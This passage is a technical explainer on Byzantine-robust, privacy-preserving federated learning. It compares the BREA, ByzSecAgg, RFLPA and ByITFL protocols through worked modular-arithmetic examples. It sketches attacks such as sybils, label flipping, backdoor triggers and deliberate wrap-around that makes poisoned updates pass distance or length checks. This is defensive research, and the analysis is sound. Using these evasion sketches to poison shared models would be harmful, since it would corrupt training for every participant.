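Both rules can have large errors on large models. If the only assumption is that honest gradients have limited variance in every direction, the rules' error can be √d times the best achievable, where d is the number of parameters, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022). For the network with 199,210 parameters, √d is about 446.

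Bulyan combines distances with medians. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) introduced it because a distance summarizes the whole update and can hide a large change in one entry. If honest updates typically differ by 0.01 in each of 10,000 entries, the distance between them is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. An attacker can copy the honest average, change one entry by 0.5, and still be closer to the honest updates than they are to each other. Bulyan first applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select N − 2A updates. Then, for each entry, it averages the N − 4A selected values closest to their median. This reduces how far an attacker can shift any one entry by a factor on the order of √d. But Bulyan needs N ≥ 4A + 3, so 40 participants can include at most 9 Byzantine ones, compared with 18 for Krum. In the experiments of *Aggressive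 or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024), Bulyan didn't consistently beat multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, partly because its first step removed honest participants. However, it prevented the complete failures that each simpler rule suffered under some attacks.

FoolsGold treats updates that are too similar as suspicious, which is almost the opposite of Krum's logic. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, designed it to defend against sybils, fake participants controlled by one attacker. Sybils share a goal, so their updates point in similar directions, while the updates of honest participants with different data vary more. The server adds up each participant's updates over time, measures the angles between these totals, and gives less weight to participants whose totals closely match another's. It doesn't need to know the number of attackers.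 In one test, 990 sybils tried to make a digit classifier read ones as sevens, and FoolsGold stopped them with only 10 honest participants. Without a defence, two sybils against ten honest participants were enough to get 96.2% of ones misread. FoolsGold is weakest against a lone attacker, whose updates resemble no one else's, so Fung and colleagues recommend combining it with a rule such as multi-Krum. The server also has to store a history for every participant, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of participants, which *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) identifies as a limit on its scale.

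These rules are hard to rank from published results because, as Raj P V and colleagues point out, studies use different datasets, attacks and measures of success.

### Why distances suit secret shares

All of these rules assume that the server can read the updates. If participants hold the updates only as secret shares, the choice of rule depends largely on which operations each rule needs. A squared distance needs subtraction, multiplication and addition, all of which can be done on shares. *ByzSecAgg* (Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire, 2023) classes it as a bilinear computation. This means it never multiplies more than two hidden numbers together, so the degree of the sharing only doubles, from T to 2T.

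Computing a median requires finding which of two hidden numbers is larger, and arithmetic on shares doesn't show that directly. Modulo 17, the numbers 9 to 16 stand for negative values, so we can compare two numbers by subtracting one from the other and testing whether the result is in that range. A polynomial that performs this test must equal 0 at the nine values from 0 to 8 and 1 at the other eight. Because it has nine zeros, its degree is at least 9, so computing it directly on the shares would produce a sharing of degree 9T or more. With a realistic prime in the billions, the polynomial's degree would also be in the billions. Secure comparison protocols avoid this by working on the individual bits of the numbers, but this usually takes several more rounds of messages between participants.

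The number of comparisons also matters. With 40 participants there are 780 pairwise distances, however long the updates are, and once the server has restored these distances, it can sort them as ordinary numbers. A median has to be found securely for every parameter, and finding the median of 40 values takes at least 39 comparisons. For the network with 199,210 parameters, that means at least about 7.8 million secure comparisons per round. The trimmed mean and the second step of Bulyan have the same problem.

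Multi-Krum also works well with secure aggregation because it keeps or rejects whole updates. Once the server has announced its choice, participants can add up their shares of the chosen updates, and the server restores only the sum. Plain Krum chooses a single update, so the sum would reveal that participant's update to the server. This is why So and colleagues have the server select several updates.

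## How can the server compare updates it cannot see?

In BREA, the protocol by So and colleagues, the participants measure the distances between updates using secret shares, and the server runs multi-Krum on the results. It was the first protocol to combine privacy with this kind of filtering using only one server. Each round has five steps:

1. Each participant rounds the entries of its update to whole numbers modulo a large prime p.
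2. It splits the rounded update into shares and sends one to every other participant. It also publishes commitments, short values that bind it to data it hasn't revealed, so that the others can check their shares.
3. Each participant takes its shares of every two updates, computes the squared distance between them, and sends the results to the server.
4. The server recovers the true distances, selects m updates with multi-Krum, and announces whose updates it has selected.
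5. Each participant adds up its shares of the selected updates and sends the total to the server, which recovers the sum of those updates.

### Rounding the update

Before sharing its update, each participant multiplies every entry by a number q, which was 1,024 in the main experiments, and rounds the result up or down at random. For example, multiplying an entry of 0.0003 by q gives about 0.31. Ordinary rounding would always turn this into 0, so a parameter whose updates stayed this small would never change. BREA rounds it up to 1 with probability 0.31 and down to 0 with probability 0.69, which gives the right value on average.

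Random rounding adds a typical error of at most 1/(2q) to each entry, or about 0.0005 when q is 1,024. Krum's guarantee holds only if the noise in honest updates stays below a limit, and rounding error counts towards that limit. If an entry already has a typical error of 0.001, rounding with this q raises it to at most about 0.0011. A larger q reduces the rounding error, and training went better with larger values of q in the experiments. But a larger q also increases the distances, which must stay below the prime.

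### Checking the shares

Shamir's scheme assumes that whoever splits a secret does so correctly. Feldman (1987), in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing*, pointed out that a dishonest participant could hand out inconsistent shares. Suppose a participant shares the number 5 using the line 5 + 3x modulo 31. The correct shares at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 8, 11 and 14. If the third holder gets 20 instead of 14, the first and second holders together recover 5, while the first and third recover 2. In BREA, honest participants with such shares would report distances that contradict each other, and the server couldn't tell their reports from deliberately false ones.

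Feldman's solution, which BREA adopts, is to publish the coefficients of the line as exponents. In this example everyone can use powers of 7 modulo 311. These repeat after 31 steps, so the exponents behave like numbers modulo 31. The participant publishes two commitments:

- 7⁵ = 13 for the secret, 5
- 7³ = 32 for the slope, 3

The second holder should have received 5 + 2 × 3 = 11. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so 7¹¹ should equal 13 × 32² modulo 311. Both come to 250, so the holder accepts the share. If it had received 12, it would have computed 7¹² = 195 modulo 311 and known something was wrong. The holder can check its share without asking the sender or the other holders.

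To get from 13 back to 5, an observer has to find a discrete logarithm, the same problem that protects the secret numbers in Diffie–Hellman. To keep the updates private, So and colleagues rely on this problem being hard. But Feldman warned that anyone can test guesses if an encryption method always turns the same message into the same code. In this example, the first six powers of 7 are 1, 7, 49, 32, 224 and 13, so an observer who tries 0, 1, 2 and so on finds the secret, 5, on the sixth guess.

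The entries of a real update are also easy to guess, because they lie in a narrow range. An entry between −0.1 and 0.1 has only about 200 possible values when q is 1,024. The 32-bit prime used in the experiments is too small to protect even values outside the expected range, because standard algorithms find a discrete logarithm among p possibilities in roughly √p steps, or about 65,000 here. With these settings, anyone who sees the commitments can work out the updates.

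Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, described a commitment that prevents guessing. The commitment is gˢ · hᵗ, where s is the secret and t is a random number. For every possible s, exactly one t gives the same result, so the commitment reveals nothing about s, however much computing power an observer has. The shares become twice as long, because each holder also needs a share of t. A participant that could find the discrete logarithm of h to the base g could hand out inconsistent shares, so this method also needs a prime much larger than 32 bits. Pedersen also proved that no verifiable secret sharing scheme in which only the sender sends messages can protect both the secret and the correctness of the shares against unlimited computing power.

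To protect against T colluding participants, BREA also requires each participant to publish T + 1 commitments for every parameter. With T = 7 and a model of a million parameters, each participant publishes 8 million commitments per round. Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues list this large number of commitments as one of BREA's two main shortcomings, along with its inefficient way of sharing the updates themselves.

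### Measuring a distance on shares

Suppose another participant shares the number 2 with the line 2 + 7x modulo 31. The squared distance between the two secrets is (5 − 2)² = 9. Each holder subtracts one of its shares from the other and squares the result:

| | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Share of 2 | 9 | 16 | 23 |
| Difference | −1 | −5 | −9 |
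| Squared difference, modulo 31 | 1 | 25 | 19 |

The holders send the server only the numbers in the last row. The difference between the two lines is another line, 3 − 4x. Its square is a parabola whose value at x = 0 is 9, the number the server needs. The server has three points on this parabola and computes its value at zero as 3 × 1 − 3 × 25 + 19 = −53, which is 9 modulo 31.

For an update with d entries, each holder repeats the calculation for every entry and adds up the squares, so it still sends only one number for each pair of updates. The server divides each distance it recovers by q² to undo the scaling, then applies multi-Krum to the results.

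The server recovers the whole parabola, 9 + 7x + 16x², not just its value at zero. The 16 is the squared difference between the two random slopes, which the server doesn't need to know. Egger and Bitar (2025), in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, note that multiplying shares leaks extra information in this way. In their protocol, unlike BREA, participants add a random polynomial that is zero at x = 0 to their results. This randomizes the other coefficients without changing the distance, but the participants need a source of shared random numbers that the server can't see.

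### How large the prime has to be

If a squared distance is too large for the prime, it wraps around and the server gets the wrong value. So and colleagues therefore require

q² · (squared distance) < (p − 1)/2

The experiments used q = 1,024 and p = 2³² − 5. This limits the squared distance to about 2,048, so two updates can be at most about 45 apart. If the model has a million parameters, corresponding entries in the two updates can typically differ by no more than 0.045. With a billion parameters, that limit falls to 0.0014, and rounding noise alone could take up almost a quarter of the available range. Doubling q to reduce the noise would cut the limit on the squared distance to a quarter of its value.

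*Perfectly-Private Analog Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2025) shows that wrap-around can reduce a model's accuracy even when the server computes only sums. Secure aggregation didn't affect accuracy with the prime 2³¹ − 1, but accuracy dropped significantly with 2¹⁵ − 1. Distances need a larger prime than sums because they involve squares.

An attacker could also cause wrap-around on purpose. So and colleagues assume that the prime p is large enough to prevent it, but a Byzantine participant can share any numbers modulo p, and the commitments don't limit their size. Suppose an update has four entries and the prime is 31. If the attacker adds (5, 2, 1, 1) to an honest update, the squared distance between the two updates is 25 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 31. This wraps around to 0, so the updates look identical to the server. An attacker that knows roughly where the honest updates lie could try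 the same with a realistic prime. To rule this out, the protocol would also need to check the size of the entries.

Shahul and Harshan (2025) argue in *FORTA* that a small prime risks errors while a large one makes the arithmetic slow. Their protocol avoids this trade-off by computing with ordinary decimal numbers, and it hides the updates behind random noise. But decimal calculations on a computer introduce small rounding errors, and they found that attackers could disguise false shares as these errors. They changed Krum to account for how often the decoding step flags each participant. In tests with 30 participants, 10 of them Byzantine, this produced more accurate models than ordinary Krum.

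However, FORTA doesn't keep the updates private from the server. Its participants send shares of the differences between updates, whereas BREA's participants send shares of the squared distances. The server can recover the difference between any two updates, entry by entry, and once it has the sum of the selected updates, it can work out each of them. If two selected participants have the updates 5 and 2, the server learns that the difference is 3 and the sum is 7, which is enough to find both.

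### Correcting false and missing reports

A Byzantine participant can also lie about the distances it computes. Suppose five participants hold shares of the secrets 5 and 2. Their honest reports would be 1, 25, 19, 14 and 10, but the second participant sends 6 instead of 25. If the server used only the first three reports, it would get 3 × 1 − 3 × 6 + 19 = 4 instead of 9.

With all five reports, the server can look for a parabola that passes through at least four of them. Only the correct parabola does, because any parabola through four of the reports shares at least three points with the correct one, and three points determine a parabola. The server therefore learns the correct distance and which participant sent a false report.

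This is how a Reed–Solomon code works, the kind of error-correcting code that lets a scratched CD play. Trying every possible group of reports would take far too long with many participants, but there are faster methods. One of them looks for a polynomial E(x) that is zero wherever a report is false, which in this case is x − 2. Let h(x) be the correct parabola and y the number reported at x. Then

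E(x) · h(x) = E(x) · y

holds for all five participants. For the honest ones, h(x) equals y, and for the liar, both sides are zero. The server doesn't know E or h, but it knows that E has the form x + b and that E · h is a cubic with four coefficients. The five reports give five linear equations for these five unknown numbers. After solving them, the server divides the cubic by E to get the parabola.

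A missing report does less harm than a false one, because the server knows which report is missing. If two of the five participants drop out, the remaining three points still determine the parabola, as long as the other participants are honest. With five participants, the server can recover from either two dropouts or one false report.

The same reasoning works for any number of participants. To protect against T colluders, the shares lie on polynomials of degree T, and the squared distances on polynomials of degree 2T. Suppose D participants drop out and A of the rest lie. If two polynomials each matched all but A of the N − D reports, they would agree with each other at N − D − 2A or more points. Two different polynomials of degree 2T can agree at no more than 2T points. The server can therefore be sure of the right answer if

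N − D − 2A ≥ 2T + 1

*TIERSECAGG* (Joo, Hong and Shin, 2026) describes a protocol where devices vote on whether each parameter should go up or down. It uses the same trade-off, in which a false share takes up twice as much of the code's capacity as a missing one.

### Adding up the selected updates

If the server selected both participants in the example, the first holder sends 8 + 9 = 17 and the second sends 11 + 16 = 27. These totals lie on the line 7 + 10x, so the server recovers 2 × 17 − 27 = 7, which is 5 + 2. With a real update, the participants do this for each of the d entries. Byzantine participants can send false totals, but the server corrects them the same way it corrects false distances.

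The server could misuse this step by selecting just one participant. To prevent this, So and colleagues suggest that everyone agree beforehand on the number of selected updates, so that honest participants can refuse to answer if the list is too short. Participants should also refuse to answer twice in the same round. Otherwise, the server could get the sums for two lists that differ by one added participant and subtract one sum from the other to find that participant's update.

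### How many participants BREA needs

Each step of the protocol sets its own minimum for the number of participants:

| Step | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Checking the shares | N ≥ 2A + D + 1 |
| Recovering the distances | N ≥ 2A + D + 2T + 1 |
| Selecting updates with multi-Krum | N ≥ 2A + m + 3 |
| Recovering the sum | N ≥ 2A + D + T + 1 |

The sum needs fewer participants than the distances because adding shares doesn't raise the degree of the polynomial. If there are enough participants to recover the distances, there are also enough to check the shares and recover the sum. That leaves the requirements for the distances and for multi-Krum, which combine into So and colleagues' formula:

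N ≥ 2A + 1 + max(m + 2, D + 2T)

Their main experiments used N = 40, A = 12, T = 7 and m = 13. With 12 Byzantine participants, D + 2T can be at most 15. The seven colluders account for 14 of that, so the guarantee allows only one of the 40 phones to drop out. If two drop out and all 12 attackers lie, the server has 38 reports, and 38 − 2 × 12 = 14, which is one fewer than the 15 it needs.

To allow for ten dropouts, the system would have to weaken another protection. With 40 participants, if it still protected against 7 colluders (T = 7), it could tolerate only 7 Byzantine participants. If it still tolerated 12 Byzantine participants (A = 12), it could protect against only 2 colluders.

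The same limit rules out a generalized version of BREA that So and colleagues propose for large groups. In the basic protocol, the server receives 780 numbers from each of 40 participants, or 31,200 in total. The generalized version packs K distances into each polynomial, so participants send fewer numbers, but the server needs more reports to recover each polynomial. In the condition for recovering distances, 2T + 1 becomes 3K + 2T − 2. With T = 7, packing just two distances together raises this from 15 to 18. Forty participants with 12 attackers provide only 40 − 24 = 16, even if nobody drops out.

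T also covers only participants who collude with one another, as So and colleagues don't consider participants who collude with the server. SecAgg, by contrast, can be set up to withstand a certain number of participants who collude with the server.

### What BREA guarantees about training

BREA inherits Krum's guarantee that, on average, the selected updates move the model in roughly the right direction. So and colleagues also state that training converges, meaning that the gradient eventually shrinks to zero. But their assumptions contradict this. They require that, for every possible setting of the model's parameters,

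η(N, A) · √d · σ′ ≤ ‖g‖ · sin α

where g is the true gradient, α is an angle below 90 degrees, and σ′ is the typical error in one entry, including the allowance for rounding. Because of that allowance, σ′ can never be smaller than 1/(2q), so the gradient can't shrink to zero. With 40 participants, 12 of them Byzantine, a million parameters and q = 1,024, the allowance alone would require the gradient to be longer than about 12.5 at all times. BREA's guarantee, like Krum's, therefore fails towards the end of training.

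The theorem also assumes that all participants have data from the same distribution. When they do not, as So and colleagues acknowledge, a large distance may indicate either an attack or just an unusual user.

### Experiments

So and colleagues compared BREA with ordinary federated averaging on two sets of images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photos of CIFAR-10, which show ten kinds of objects. In a third test, they distributed the digits unevenly:

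| | MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Uneven MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Participants (N) | 40 | 100 |
| Byzantine participants (A) | 12 | 20 |
| Colluding participants (T) | 7 | 20 |
| Updates selected (m) | 13 | 50 |
| Dropouts the formula allows (D) | 1 | 19 |

In each round, federated averaging used the same number of updates as BREA but picked them at random. On evenly distributed MNIST, BREA with 30% Byzantine participants was about as accurate as federated averaging with none, and it learned at a similar speed. Federated averaging failed under the same attack. On CIFAR-10, with a network of about a million parameters, BREA under attack again came close to federated averaging without attackers.

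For the uneven test, So and colleagues sorted the images by digit, divided them into 200 blocks of 300, and gave each participant two blocks showing different digits. Each participant trained for five steps before sharing its update. With 20% of its participants Byzantine, BREA achieved accuracy comparable to that of federated averaging without attackers, although the theorem doesn't cover uneven data.

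But the attackers in all three tests used a crude method, sending random vectors with each entry drawn uniformly from the integers modulo p. After the server undoes the scaling, a typical entry in these vectors is about a million in size, while the entries of an honest update are usually small fractions. The tests show that BREA can cope with wildly wrong updates, but not that it can detect an attacker who makes malicious updates look like honest ones.

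Egger and Bitar later tested BREA's selection rule against more careful attackers. They trained a simple digit classifier with 40 participants, 10 of them Byzantine, on very uneven data. The classifier's accuracy was 87.1% when the attackers trained on wrong labels, 52.8% when they reversed the signs of their updates, and 45.5% when they used Fall of Empires, an attack tuned to the selection rule. Combining each update with its nearest neighbours before applying multi-Krum raised the accuracy under Fall of Empires to 60.0%.

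## Can private comparison be done with less traffic?

In BREA, every participant sends each of the others a share as long as its whole update, because each polynomial carries only one number. Two later schemes, ByzSecAgg and RFLPA, shorten the shares by putting several numbers into each polynomial. The hard part is comparing these packed updates without showing the server more than it needs.

### Packing several numbers into one polynomial

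Suppose a participant wants to share the numbers 3 and 4, working modulo 31, so that no single holder learns anything about them. Shamir's scheme would use two lines and give each holder two numbers. The participant can instead use one parabola, 3 + 4x + 6x², in which only the 6 is random. Its values at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 13, 4 and 7, so each holder gets one number.

Any three holders can work out the parabola and read off both secrets. One holder alone learns nothing, because the random coefficient could have been anything. Two holders together can narrow down the secrets but not determine them. If the secrets are a and b and the random coefficient is r, the first two holders know that a + b + r = 13 and a + 2b + 4r = 4. Eliminating r gives 3a + 2b = 17, which leaves 31 of the 961 possible pairs. Cryptographers call this packed sharing, or ramp sharing because the protection weakens gradually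 as more holders combine their shares.

In general, a participant cuts its update into K parts and adds T random vectors of the same length. Each share is then 1/K as long as the update. Any T holders together learn nothing, and K + T holders can recover everything. The parts can be the polynomial's coefficients or, in the version *NOMAI* (Sun, Sadia and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) describes, its values at K agreed points. When they are values, multiplying two polynomials multiplies the parts slot by slot.

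Packing raises the degree of the polynomial to K + T − 1, and multiplying two packed polynomials doubles it, so the server needs 2K + 2T − 1 correct reports to recover a product, compared with 2T + 1 in BREA.

### ByzSecAgg: sharing each update twice

Suppose two participants have the updates (5, 9) and (2, 5), and K is 2, so each part is a single number. The difference is (3, 4) and the squared distance is 9 + 16 = 25. If each holder subtracts its share of the second update from its share of the first, the results lie on the parabola 3 + 4x + rx², where r is random.

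In BREA, each holder would now square its result. But the square of this parabola is

9 + 24x + (16 + 6r)x² + 8rx³ + r²x⁴

The 9 is there, but the 16 is mixed with the random number r, so the server can't get 25.

Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues solve this in ByzSecAgg by having every participant share its update a second time with the parts in the opposite order. The second difference lies on 4 + 3x + sx², where s is another random number. Leaving out the random terms, the product is

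(3 + 4x)(4 + 3x) = 12 + 25x + 12x²

The squared distance is the coefficient of x. The random terms can't disturb it, because they start at x².

The same thing happens with any number of parts, K. Part k is the coefficient of x^(k−1) in the first sharing and of x^(K−k) in the second, so when the two are multiplied, the products of matching parts add up in the coefficient of x^(K−1). Products of different parts have other powers of x, and every term involving randomness has x^K or higher. If a part has many entries, the holder multiplies its two shares entry by entry and adds up the results, so it still sends the server one number for each pair of updates.

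Once the server has the distances, the scheme continues as in BREA. Each participant adds up its first-round shares of the selected updates. The first K coefficients of the resulting polynomial are the parts of the sum of those updates.

### Hiding the other coefficients

When the server recovers the product, it gets all the coefficients. In the example, these would include 12, which is the two differences multiplied together. Since the squares of the differences add up to 25, the square of their sum is 25 + 24 = 49 and the square of their difference is 25 − 24 = 1. The two differences must therefore be 3 and 4, apart from their order and sign.

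To hide these coefficients, each participant prepares a random polynomial with no x^(K−1) term for every other participant and distributes shares of it. Before sending a report on a pair of updates, a holder adds its shares of both partners' random polynomials to the report. This changes every coefficient except that of x^(K−1), which is the distance. One honest partner's polynomial is enough to hide the other coefficients, even if the other partner reveals everything to the server. Unlike the similar noise in the protocol by Egger and Bitar, these polynomials don't require a common source of random numbers.

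If K is 1, however, ByzSecAgg skips the second sharing and the noise, and each holder squares the difference as in BREA. The server then gets the same extra coefficients as in BREA.

### One commitment for a whole part

BREA needs separate commitments for every entry of an update. ByzSecAgg commits to a whole part at once. A trusted authority picks a secret number β and publishes powers of it as exponents. With powers of 7 modulo 311, as in the earlier example, and β = 5, it publishes 7 and 7⁵ = 13, but not the 5. To commit to a part with the two entries 3 and 4, a participant computes

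7³ × 13⁴ = 234

This equals 7 to the power 3 + 4β, although the participant doesn't know β. For longer parts, the authority also publishes 7 to the power β², β³ and so on, but the commitment is still a single number.

The commitment binds the participant as long as β stays secret. Someone who knew that β is 5 could replace (3, 4) with (8, 3), because 3 + 4 × 5 and 8 + 3 × 5 are both 23. Conversely, anyone who found two such vectors could solve 3 + 4β = 8 + 3β for β, and learning β is as hard as finding a discrete logarithm.

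Holders check their shares against the commitments much as in Feldman's scheme. In the second round they use the same commitments in reverse order, which stops a participant from sharing one update in the first round and another in the second. The check also ensures that the random polynomials have no x^(K−1) term, which a participant could otherwise use to change its distances.

With T = 7 and K = 3, each participant publishes 35 commitments, however long its update is. An observer can no longer guess an update one entry at a time, which is possible in BREA, and the scheme requires a prime too large for brute force. But the commitment to a part contains no random number, so anyone who guesses the whole part can confirm the guess. For example, a part that is all zeros always has the commitment 1.

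### How far an update can be cut up

The server must recover the distances even if D participants drop out and A of them lie. This limits the number of parts:

K ≤ (N − D + 1)/2 − A − T

BREA's main experiments had 40 participants, 12 of them Byzantine, with 7 colluders and room for one dropout. With those numbers, the limit is 40/2 − 12 − 7 = 1 part, so ByzSecAgg couldn't pack anything. Packing reduces traffic only with three or more parts, because with two, each participant would send two half-length shares instead of one full-length share.

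Packing therefore suits groups with few attackers. In a group of 40 participants where at most 4 are Byzantine, 4 collude and 8 drop out, K can be 8, and participants send each other a quarter as much data as in BREA. With 1,000 participants in the same proportions, K can be 200.

Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues calculated the traffic but didn't train any models. ByzSecAgg selects updates with the same rule as BREA, so its accuracy and weaknesses should be the same. Its convergence theorem also uses BREA's assumption about the gradient, which rules out the convergence to zero stated in the theorem.

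### FLTrust and the root dataset

Both schemes compare every update with every other. The FLTrust rule (Cao et al., 2021) instead compares each update with a single reference, u₀, which the server produces in every round by training on a small, clean root dataset. *RFLPA* (Mai, Yan and Pang, 2024) builds a private version of this rule.

The server gives each participant's update uᵢ a trust score:

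TSᵢ = max(0, ⟨uᵢ, u₀⟩ / (‖uᵢ‖ · ‖u₀‖))

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two updates. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The rule replaces negative values with 0. It also rescales every update to the length of the reference, so an attacker gains nothing by sending huge numbers. The result is the average of the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

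Suppose the reference is (3, 4), which has length 5:

| Update | Rescaled | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | (4, 3) | 0.96 |
| (0, 10) | (0, 5) | 0.80 |
| (400, −300) | (4, −3) | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | (−3, −4) | 0 |

The weighted average is (0.96 × (4, 3) + 0.80 × (0, 5)) / 1.76, or about (2.2, 3.9). The last two updates have no effect.

Unlike Krum, this rule doesn't require the number of attackers to be known, and it needs 40 comparisons for 40 participants instead of 780. Mai and colleagues also say it withstands a majority of attackers. That is true if the attackers' updates point away from the reference, because such updates score zero however many there are. But if nearly all participants are attackers and their updates point almost at right angles to the reference, dividing by the sum of the scores turns their combined update into a full-length step in the wrong direction, even though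 each scores very little.

Mai and colleagues state a bound on how far the trained model can end up from the best one, for any number of attackers. The bound multiplies the initial error by at least c + 2γL every round. Here γ is the learning rate, L limits how quickly the gradient can change, and c is the fraction of the error that may remain after a step along the true gradient. Such a step covers at most a fraction γL of the distance to the best model, so c is at least 1 − γL. The factor is then at least 1 + γL, so the bound grows every round and doesn't guarantee that training converges.

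### How RFLPA computes the scores

RFLPA uses packed sharing with the parts as values at agreed points. A round has four steps:

1. The server shares out its reference update and announces its length. Each participant rescales its own update to that length and shares it with the others.
2. For each update, the holders multiply their shares by their shares of the reference, and by themselves to get the squared length. They split the results into new shares and pass these on.
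3. The holders combine the new shares and send the results to the server, which checks the lengths and computes the trust scores.
4. The holders multiply their shares of each update by its trust score, add them up and send the totals. The server recovers the weighted sum.

All messages between participants pass through the server, encrypted and signed. BREA assumes instead that participants can contact one another directly.

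The server checks the length of each update because an attacker could skip the rescaling. It requires ‖uᵢ‖² ≤ ‖u₀‖² instead of exact equality, since rounding an update to whole numbers changes its length slightly. RFLPA always rounds towards zero so that an honest update can't fail the check. This means very small entries always become zero, which BREA's random rounding was designed to avoid.

The check has the same gap as BREA's distances. The server learns the squared length only modulo a prime, so an attacker can pass by choosing entries whose squared length wraps around to a small number. To prevent this, the protocol would also have to check the size of individual entries.

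### Revealing a sum but not its parts

Packing creates a new leak in the second step. Suppose an update is (4, 3) and the reference is (3, 4). The dot product is 12 + 12 = 24, which is all the server should learn. But packed shares keep the two products in separate slots, so the server would recover both. Since it knows the reference, it could divide the products by 3 and 4 to get the update. With long updates, each slot holds the sum of many products, so the leak is smaller, but the server would still learn K numbers instead of one.

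Re-sharing prevents this. Let the parts be the values at x = 0 and x = −1, and work modulo 31. With one random coefficient in each, the update could lie on 4 + 3x + 2x² and the reference on 3 + x². Five holders, at x = 1 to 5, multiply their shares and get 5, 2, 0, 13 and 10. A fixed formula turns these numbers into the value at x = 0, another gives the value at x = −1, and adding the two formulas gives the sum of both:

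20 × 5 − 50 × 2 + 55 × 0 − 29 × 13 + 6 × 10 = −317

This is 24 modulo 31. If the server had the five numbers, it could also use the separate formulas to find the two products. So each holder keeps its number secret and splits it into new shares for the others. The formula only adds and multiplies by known constants, so each holder can apply it to the five new shares it has received and get a share of 24. The server recovers 24 from these shares but never sees the two 12s.

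This step also lowers the polynomial's degree to what it was before the multiplication. ByzSecAgg has to share long updates twice to get a single number for each distance, while RFLPA shares them once and then re-shares only the short results.

RFLPA uses constant-size commitments similar to those in ByzSecAgg, but it has each participant choose the secret number behind its own commitments. A dishonest participant that knows this number can make false shares pass the check, just as someone who knew β could swap (3, 4) for (8, 3). To prevent this, the number would have to come from someone the participant doesn't control.

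### Accuracy with 30% attackers

Mai and colleagues simulated 10,000 clients, of which 100 took part in each of 200 rounds, and gave the server 200 clean examples. Attackers either sent random vectors or flipped the labels of their training data. The data were MNIST digits, small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and CIFAR-10 photos:

| Data | Attack | Plain averaging | BREA | RFLPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
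| MNIST | none | 98% | 94% | 96% |
| | random updates, 30% | 32% | 93% | 95% |
| | flipped labels, 30% | 82% | 93% | 95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | none | 88% | 84% | 84% |
| | random updates, 30% | 45% | 81% | 82% |
| | flipped labels, 30% | 69% | 81% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 76% | 70% | 74% |
| | random updates, 30% | 13% | 68% | 69% |
| | flipped labels, 30% | 59% | 65% | 69% |

RFLPA outperforms BREA by only one to four percentage points under attack, so the main reason to prefer it is its lower traffic. When nobody attacks, both schemes perform a few points below plain averaging.

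The random updates are easy to spot because their entries have a standard deviation of 200. Mai and colleagues also tried three stealthier attacks on CIFAR-10, comparing RFLPA only with plain averaging. Under an attack designed to evade Krum, with 30% attackers, RFLPA reached 70% accuracy and plain averaging reached 11%. Under two backdoor attacks, RFLPA's accuracy on images with the trigger was 66% and 69%, compared with 28% and 19% for plain averaging. None of these attacks was designed to evade RFLPA's rule.

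The attackers in these tests poison their updates but otherwise follow the protocol. RFLPA can tolerate far fewer participants who falsify their shares. The experiments assume polynomials of degree 40, which become degree 80 after multiplication. Re-sharing brings the degree back to 40, so the server needs only 41 correct reports at the end, but the re-sharing itself requires 81 correct multiplication results from the 100 participants. Correcting each false result takes two extra results, so the protocol can handle at most nine participants who lie, and only if no more than one other drops out. The settings are also meant to allow for 20 dropouts, but that would leave only 80 results, one fewer than re-sharing needs.

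### The cost of needing clean data

Two hundred labelled examples are easy to collect if the task is recognizing digits. *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (Xia, Hofmeister and colleagues, 2025) suggests labelling part of a public dataset by hand. For private messages or hospital records, however, the server would need examples of the kind of data that federated learning is supposed to leave on people's devices.

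The server's examples also have to be representative. RFLPA's theorem assumes that the root dataset and every participant's data come from the same distribution. If the root dataset contains no examples of a rare disease, the reference update can't reflect what a hospital has learned from its patients with that disease. An honest but unusual participant may then get a low score or none. Mai and colleagues tested RFLPA on uneven data that changed during training. With 30% of participants sending random updates, it reached 90% accuracy on MNIST and 77% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 29% and 18% for plain averaging. But the server's examples covered the whole task, so the experiment didn't test an unrepresentative root dataset.

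RFLPA can also work without a root dataset, for example by using its packing and re-sharing to compute distances for Krum. This requires more computation than the trust scores do. Mai and colleagues expect it to match BREA's accuracy because both use the same selection rule.

Another option is to compare each participant's retrained model with the previous shared model and reject the retrained model if the cosine similarity is below zero. With 30% attackers sending random updates, this gave 91% accuracy on MNIST and 75% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 95% and 82% for RFLPA with clean data. The test is weak, though, because a retrained model is the old model plus a change, and if the change is shorter than the old model, the cosine is positive whatever the change's direction. The random updates were large enough to fail the test, but a careful attacker could send updates small enough to pass.

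### Keeping the scores secret

ByzSecAgg reveals all the distances to the server, and RFLPA reveals the trust scores. Xia and colleagues designed two schemes, ByITFL and LoByITFL, in which the server sees only the final weighted sum. Both schemes also start from FLTrust, but the participants compute and apply the weights while everything is still in shares.

The obstacle is the rule that turns negative cosines into zero, because shares allow only addition and multiplication. Xia and colleagues replace the rule with a polynomial. As an illustration, (1 + c)²/4 gives an update with cosine c = 1 a weight of 1 and an update with c = −1 a weight of zero. But it gives an update at right angles (c = 0) a weight of 0.25, where FLTrust would give zero. A polynomial of higher degree can follow the original rule more closely, but it requires more participants.

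ByITFL computes this polynomial with Lagrange coded computing. Coded computing spreads a calculation over many machines so that a coordinator can recover the result even if some answers are late, missing or false. The Lagrange version places the parts of an update at agreed points, as RFLPA does, and works for any polynomial. If τ is the degree of the weighting polynomial, ByITFL needs

N ≥ 2A + D + (τ + 2)(K + T − 1) + 1

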